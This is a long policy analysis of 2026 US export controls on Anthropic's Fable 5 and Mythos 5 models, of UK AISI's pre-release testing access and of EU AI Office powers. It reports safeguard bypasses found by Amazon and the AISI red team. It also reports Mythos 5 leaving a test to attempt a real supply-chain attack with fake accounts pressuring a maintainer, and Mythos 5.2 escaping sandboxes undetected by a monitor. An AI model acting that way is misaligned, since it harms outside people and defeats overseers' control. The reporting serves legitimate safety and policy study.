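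The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The order also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the system would cover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, objects that nobody outside the US government can see these criteria and that Washington gets its preview before any other country.

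### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for exports of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the passage published in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

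The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By the end of the evening, it had disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the next most advanced.

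### How a letter to one company can impose a licence requirement

Most export controls apply to published lists of goods and technologies, but BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes them as a fairly regular tool for controlling sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

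Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the agency require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or several other named countries. BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not have assumed it would get a licence for a British bank.

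No close American ally is on the regulation's list of countries. Lutnick said he feared that intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown accepted that this risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on those grounds.

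A company that receives such a letter has few ways to contest it. Congress exempted export-control decisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for demanding consultation on a new rule or asking a court to strike down an arbitrary one. There are few checks inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Foreign governments have no role in the procedure.

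One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a "deemed export" as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Under this principle, a Polish inspector in California would probably have needed a licence to examine a model's weights. "Foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad.

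It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the actual technology. But users never receive the weights. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. It might also have denied access to the weights to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

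Commerce could argue instead that some of the model's answers are technology, such as those containing the information needed to develop a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not any category of answer, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help someone build.

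The remaining possibility is that access itself is the export. That would contradict BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on computing over the internet. Mayer Brown found both still posted on the agency's website, along with a similar opinion from 2011. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

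Harvard Law Review expects the government to cite distillation to argue that a model's answers can be deemed exports. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives them some of the technology without access to the weights. The objection is that the rules on deemed exports don't cover a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably shouldn't count as deemed exports just because someone could use them for distillation.

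This argument helps foreigners inside the United States more than users abroad, since sending object code out of the country can still be an export. For a user in London, the question is whether Anthropic sent a controlled item to Britain, and it sent only the model's answer. On balance, the claim that access is an export looks weak. BIS narrowed its old position on rented computing power in the November 2026 rule, but Commerce withdrew the June order without explaining when a model's answer counts as an export. The legal weakness of the claim did not help allied users at the time, because Anthropic had to comply before anyone could contest it.

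### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, Sacks also said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that the export order was a last resort.

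The main argument for the order is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious choice was to cut off access first and judge the technical merits later. A government can restore access after a suspension but cannot take back what a hostile intelligence service has already learned.

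Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said it had seen the technique expose a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. No tester, it said, had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

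Anthropic's later tests supported its reply. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 could therefore do little to protect anyone from such code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to end the restrictions.

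These results are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass, which might have worked on harder tasks than the ones Amazon tried. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that does such work. While Fable 5 was off, an allied laboratory could not query it to check these judgements.

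The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) argues that Anthropic's position is contradictory. The company described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely, then argued that a way round Fable's safeguards gave attackers nothing special. Both claims can be true if the bypass opened only a small part of what the model could do. But then the case for selling Fable 5 depends entirely on the quality of its safeguards, which an outside tester would want to examine.

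Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, though that does not prove this political dispute caused it. Foreign customers would have lost the models either way, but an ally trying to predict the next order would have to follow Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon as well as the technical evidence.

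### Who kept access and who lost it

| Model | Before the order | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 200 selected organisations | Some kept it, including Dragos and Cisco | Not covered by the new permission | Not part of the restoration |
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees | The same US organisations, with talks about adding others |
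| Fable 5 (9 June) | General public | No customers | No customers | General public worldwide |

Dragos and Cisco, the two companies that confirmed they had kept Mythos Preview, are both American. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access Anthropic had offered the EU only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. No figures are available for how many software repairs it delayed. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, but Mythos 5 was better at finding difficult ones.

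Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for further testing by foreign governments. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash partly caused by AI.

SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, who had discussed the shutdown with a manager at a large cloud provider. He said many organisations had set their automated systems to use Anthropic's latest model by default, and when it disappeared over the weekend, those systems stopped working, often without any alert.

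### Reactions among allies and in Congress

The European Commission's public response was mild, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that same week, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended as a guest. President Macron met him separately. RUSI reports that the European leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not cover the order and produced nothing conclusive, though there was talk at the summit of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access.

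In Britain the order strengthened the case for domestic models. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced plans to design what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the government had announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Mishcon de Reya doubts that these efforts will close the gap soon, since no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It also observes that a domestic American dispute is enough to cut off Britain's access, even if the United States is not hostile to Britain.

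*Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, from another British law firm, Bristows, compares the order to American controls on encryption software in the 1990s and suggests that governments struggle to sustain such controls for long. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because anyone who had a copy of an encryption program could keep running it and pass it on, while nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners has a copy of Fable 5.

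Members of Congress from both parties also objected. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, four of them asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. None of their 12 numbered questions was about allied governments.

### The partial return on 26 June, and GPT-5.6

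Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at an American power company named in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the company's systems, but power companies in Britain could not use the model. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

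OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, also to a short list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do and had restricted the release at the government's request. It called the restriction a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks.

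Commerce got this result without an export letter. The executive order of 2 June had made cooperation voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. An informal request may be harder for allies to deal with than an export order, because there is no licence to apply for and no legal text to challenge.

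### The end of the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter does not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

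Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it in close cooperation with the US government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. Talks between Anthropic and Washington therefore made the model slightly more restrictive for programmers in Berlin and Tokyo.

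Anthropic also promised the US government more access before future releases. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, American officials will be able to test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff and a large allocation of computing power. Anthropic said it hoped this could become a template for global coordination, but it made no matching promise to allied governments.

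SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned only after "the introduction of a nationality-verification regime". This appears to be wrong. Anthropic's announcement of the return describes the new classifier in detail but mentions no nationality checks, and a later Anthropic post describes Fable 5 as "available globally for all users". There was also no longer a legal reason for such checks, because Lutnick's statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, removed the licence requirement for deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. Similar claims had circulated earlier. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote of access returning on 18 June with extra screening, but both models were still off then.

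### Why access returned, and for whom

The order shows that the US government can end an ally's access to a frontier model within hours, without giving the ally or the developer a hearing. Before June 2026, this fear was plausible but rested mainly on analogies with chips and banking. The order is weaker evidence that an ally would lose access for long. The public got Fable 5 back in under three weeks, and Rozenshtein noted early on that the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

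The speed with which access was restored offers little comfort. The order was so broad that Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too, and they had lawyers, members of Congress and a large commercial stake in getting the model back. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and there would probably have been less pressure in Washington to restore access for everyone else. The arrangement of 26 June came close to this by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations while allied ones waited.

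Some international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the order ended. Commerce no longer required a licence, but on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about which partners could have the model. An ally could not gain access by getting the export order struck down, because the order was already gone. It needed Anthropic's agreement, and in practice Washington's, for each new model. UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September.

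## Britain's AI Security Institute and the US request to test first

UK AISI probably has better access to American frontier models than any other allied body. Developers often let it test a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. But the institute has no legal right to this access, and it lost some in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October, after British lobbying.

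### How the institute got its access

The British government founded the institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where developers and governments agreed on testing new models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that started earlier that year with £100 million, and in February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator.

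Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that leading developers have voluntarily let the institute test their models before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models. In return for taking part, companies get a skilled team to attack their products and can fix some of the faults before customers find them.

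Bloomberg, as Stan reports, calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its own budget is hard to determine because ministers announce its funding together with other spending. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. The £500 million covers tests of frontier models, but also AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been effective at bringing top technical people into government.

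Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, often with British help. Several of these bodies use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models, as do independent evaluators in the United States.

In its published tests in 2026, the institute mostly queried models with their safeguards removed or their written reasoning visible. None of the tests discussed below required British staff to hold a model's weights. A company can grant this kind of access more easily because it doesn't hand over a copy of the model, but it can also easily withdraw the access.

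### From a weak network to a hardened one

Much of the institute's best-known work tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that month that the institute had rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks.

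The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute made it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted for a model to find. Zero Energy had none, so its builders did not know whether anyone could break in, and a model that did would have found a weakness they had missed.

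UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. The times and costs below are the medians Constantin reports.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
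| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The samples are small, so luck may have affected the results. At 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and Mythos Preview's three in ten on the older range with a rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even at the ends of these ranges least favourable to Astra, it did better on a hardened network in November than Mythos Preview had done on a weak one in April.

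The conditions favoured the models in other ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A customer using the public version would also have to get past its safeguards. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user could break into a real company, and better evidence of what someone could do with a stolen copy, or after getting round the safeguards, against a company that doesn't watch its network closely. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

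The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, roughly a week before OpenAI launched the model. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than seven days if done one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could barely finish two consecutive runs in four days. As developers build models that work longer on a single task, testers will fit fewer attempts into a few days unless the developer lets them run many copies in parallel.

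Money was a much smaller constraint, since all 12 runs cost about $2,000 in model usage at the median price. Britain needed skilled people, months of preparation and OpenAI's permission, but hardly any chips of its own for this test.

### Progress against Fable 5's safeguards

The institute also tests whether safeguards work. Xander Davies leads its red team, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, he announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", another term for a universal bypass. The technology site The Stack quotes Davies as saying that the team needed only a few hours to make the model answer malicious questions. After two more days of testing, the bypass sometimes also worked when the model was using software tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

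Anthropic said a few days later that no tester had found a universal bypass. That is consistent with Davies's statement, since he claimed only progress. But it is less reassuring when one of the most expert teams had so little time to look, while a determined attacker would have weeks or months. The team's progress doesn't show that it would have succeeded with more time, since some defences hold against all but the simplest uses of a bypass, and this bypass worked only "sometimes" on longer tasks.

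Three days after Davies's announcement, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from the model. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that the AI Security Institute could not help Anthropic with its safeguards while the ban lasted. Officials had imposed the ban because of a weakness in those safeguards, but it also excluded the institute's team, which had just shown it could find such weaknesses quickly.

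### When the tests themselves went wrong

In one evaluation, the institute gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

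In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people would install. It submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm but called it a serious incident. The institute discovered the problem in July and published a report on 4 August. It has since turned off internet access by default and strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models.

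The incident matters to the later dispute because a government might reasonably hesitate to send a powerful model, with its safeguards off, to a laboratory that had failed to contain one. But American tests had similar failures. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. The British incident is a good argument for common rules for isolating dangerous models, but a weaker one for letting only Americans test them.

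The institute later tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation that involved no real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out these attacks in 29.2% of the runs, creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Together, the two tests suggest that the behaviour is not limited to one company's models. An outside body can discover this more easily than either developer can.

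### Mythos 5.1 and the request from Washington

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations but not to UK AISI, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

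During the same period, OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The rollout began on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the test in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and said the institute continued to work closely with developers, "including Anthropic". At that point, Mythos 5.1 could reasonably have seemed an isolated case.

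Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. President Trump had met Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, at the United Nations two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

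It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models in September and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. But other reports describe a request rather than an order, and Mythos 5.1 was already out when September began. An American official told Politico that US review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy may predate the launch of Mythos 5.1. It would also mean that either US agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before British testers received it, or OpenAI didn't follow the policy.

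Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The company had used similar language about Mythos 5 at the end of June, when Commerce withdrew its export order. The US government's wishes therefore probably influenced the decision, whether or not anyone had yet sent a specific request about UK AISI.

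### The official reason

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can will also find flaws in American government networks. If US agencies test it first, they can repair those flaws before more people know how to find them. Every additional group with access to a model that has its safeguards off, even a trusted one like Britain's institute, adds some risk of a leak, a stolen password or an accident like the one in July.

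The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". This is an argument about ownership, so it would justify having Britain test second even if British testing posed no risk.

The security argument would be more convincing if the US government had treated other outsiders the same way. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected private American organisations while UK AISI waited. Some of those organisations operate systems that Washington wants to protect, which is a good reason to give them early access but a weak reason to exclude an allied laboratory that could help find faults in the model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

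Testing second could also leave British testers with only a few days, or none, if American agencies use most of the 30 days before release that the executive order of 2 June allows and the company keeps its launch date. A company could let both governments test at once, but the White House had asked it not to. It could also delay the launch, but competition discourages that.

### Britain's response and the reversal

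The Cabinet Office did not publicly criticise Anthropic, saying only that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied the Trump administration.

Others drew harsher conclusions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called the refusal "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A network of foreign safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute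 relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. On the American side, the lawyer Preston Byrne, who does not speak for the government, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily. The comment shows how an unrelated dispute could become a condition of access when no rule sets the conditions.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without acting against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report. Narayan was due to give a speech in London the day after the report appeared, arguing that AI companies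 must strengthen their security and cannot regulate themselves, which suggests that Britain had not dropped its case for regulation to regain access.

Better evidence for the reversal came in November. Besides the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. The Next Web had written in September that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release, as Mythos 5.2 did. The dispute also did not end cooperation on models the institute already had. On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI both published separate investigations of the July incident.

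The tests of Mythos 5.2 covered more than hacking. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines whether a second AI system, acting as a monitor, could catch a model misbehaving. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from other systems. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made were undetected escapes, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The model refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

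Without writing down its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Testers learn less from reading a model's reasoning when the model can do more of it without writing it down. In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, which makes its good behaviour there harder to trust. Both results make it more valuable to study a model's internal activity, which requires deeper access than any of these tests used.

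### What Britain lost

The direct loss was limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the American request and the report of its reversal. But Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the reversal, so it was too late for a pre-release test. Testing after launch can still find faults, but it can't influence the launch or protect the first customers.

Few of those customers were British. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the main risk to Britain was that someone would steal the model or misuse it from abroad. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen Mythos 5.1 in September, the NCSC would have had to prepare British networks for it without the institute's measurements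 of the model's capabilities. British defenders could have made some estimate from the institute's earlier tests of Mythos 5.

No evidence links the missed test to any attack or accident. The greater harm seems to be that Britain can no longer plan on having access. A cyber range takes months to build, and it is much less useful if the institute never gets the model it was meant to test. The institute's results are also more useful when they can be compared, as with the same test on three OpenAI models, and each missing model leaves a gap in the record.

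Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on pre-release tests. They suggest that it help British companies that sell AI testing, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and study how to verify what AI agents have done. It could also continue to test open-weight models on British computers, which needs no developer's permission. These are sensible uses of a skilled staff, and Washington could not easily stop them. But ministers would not learn from this work what the newest closed model can do before it reaches the market, and the ability to find that out distinguishes UK AISI from most other laboratories.

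The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only Parliament could grant that power. The dispute suggests that a law requiring companies to share models would help, but less than Newton-Rex's criticism implies. Because the system was voluntary, Anthropic could follow the US request without legal consequences in Britain. A legal duty would have forced it to weigh that request against the risk of losing British customers. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so a law that applied only to models sold there might not have covered it.

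Even with full access, the institute could evaluate models but not constrain them. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time, and OpenAI launched it within about a week. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the institute's results supported that rating, and the public version had its safeguards on. The launch may well have been justified, but if the institute had disagreed, it could only have advised OpenAI against launching or told the public.

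### The letter of 29 November

The institute used its advisory role most forcefully in a letter dated 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked them to publish the letter and discussed it before a committee of MPs on 30 November.

The letter deals mainly with AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the possibility of AI improving itself with no people involved "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read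 their conclusion to the committee. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it.

UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains the reasoning. AI agents at the leading companies already write code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. If this cycle speeds up, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested the safeguards. The primer adds that progress could slow down, and nobody knows how far or how fast this automation will go.

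The institute's work gives this concern some support. Its staff spent five months on a range they expected to last, and both Astra models solved it the first time the institute tried them. This shows how quickly a test can become too easy, but not that AI is driving its own improvement, since more chips, more money and better human research could produce the same result.

Most of the evidence on that question is inside the companies. Testers can measure how well a model does research tasks, but they can't learn from querying it how much of a company's research its models already do, how much human review remains, or how much faster the work has become. To find out, they would have to audit the company's internal records and interview its staff. On 28 November, Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind some of these questions, including what they were seeing in their own research.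 He has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, but they are free to decline, just as Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1.

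## The European Union and models it could regulate but not reach

The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and access from developers, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. Yet ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent that summer waiting for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already given to selected partners. The new powers did not entitle ENISA to the model, because they are meant for checking compliance with the Act. It is also unclear how far they apply when a developer keeps a model off the European market or the US government forbids its export.

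### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has four main powers to enforce these duties and delegates most of the enforcement to the AI Office.

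| Article | Power | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request the developer's documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance | The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | Documents were not enough to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk in the EU |
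| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Measures to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Refusing access under Article 92 is also punishable in itself, so the Office does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before demanding access. For a company with €40 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

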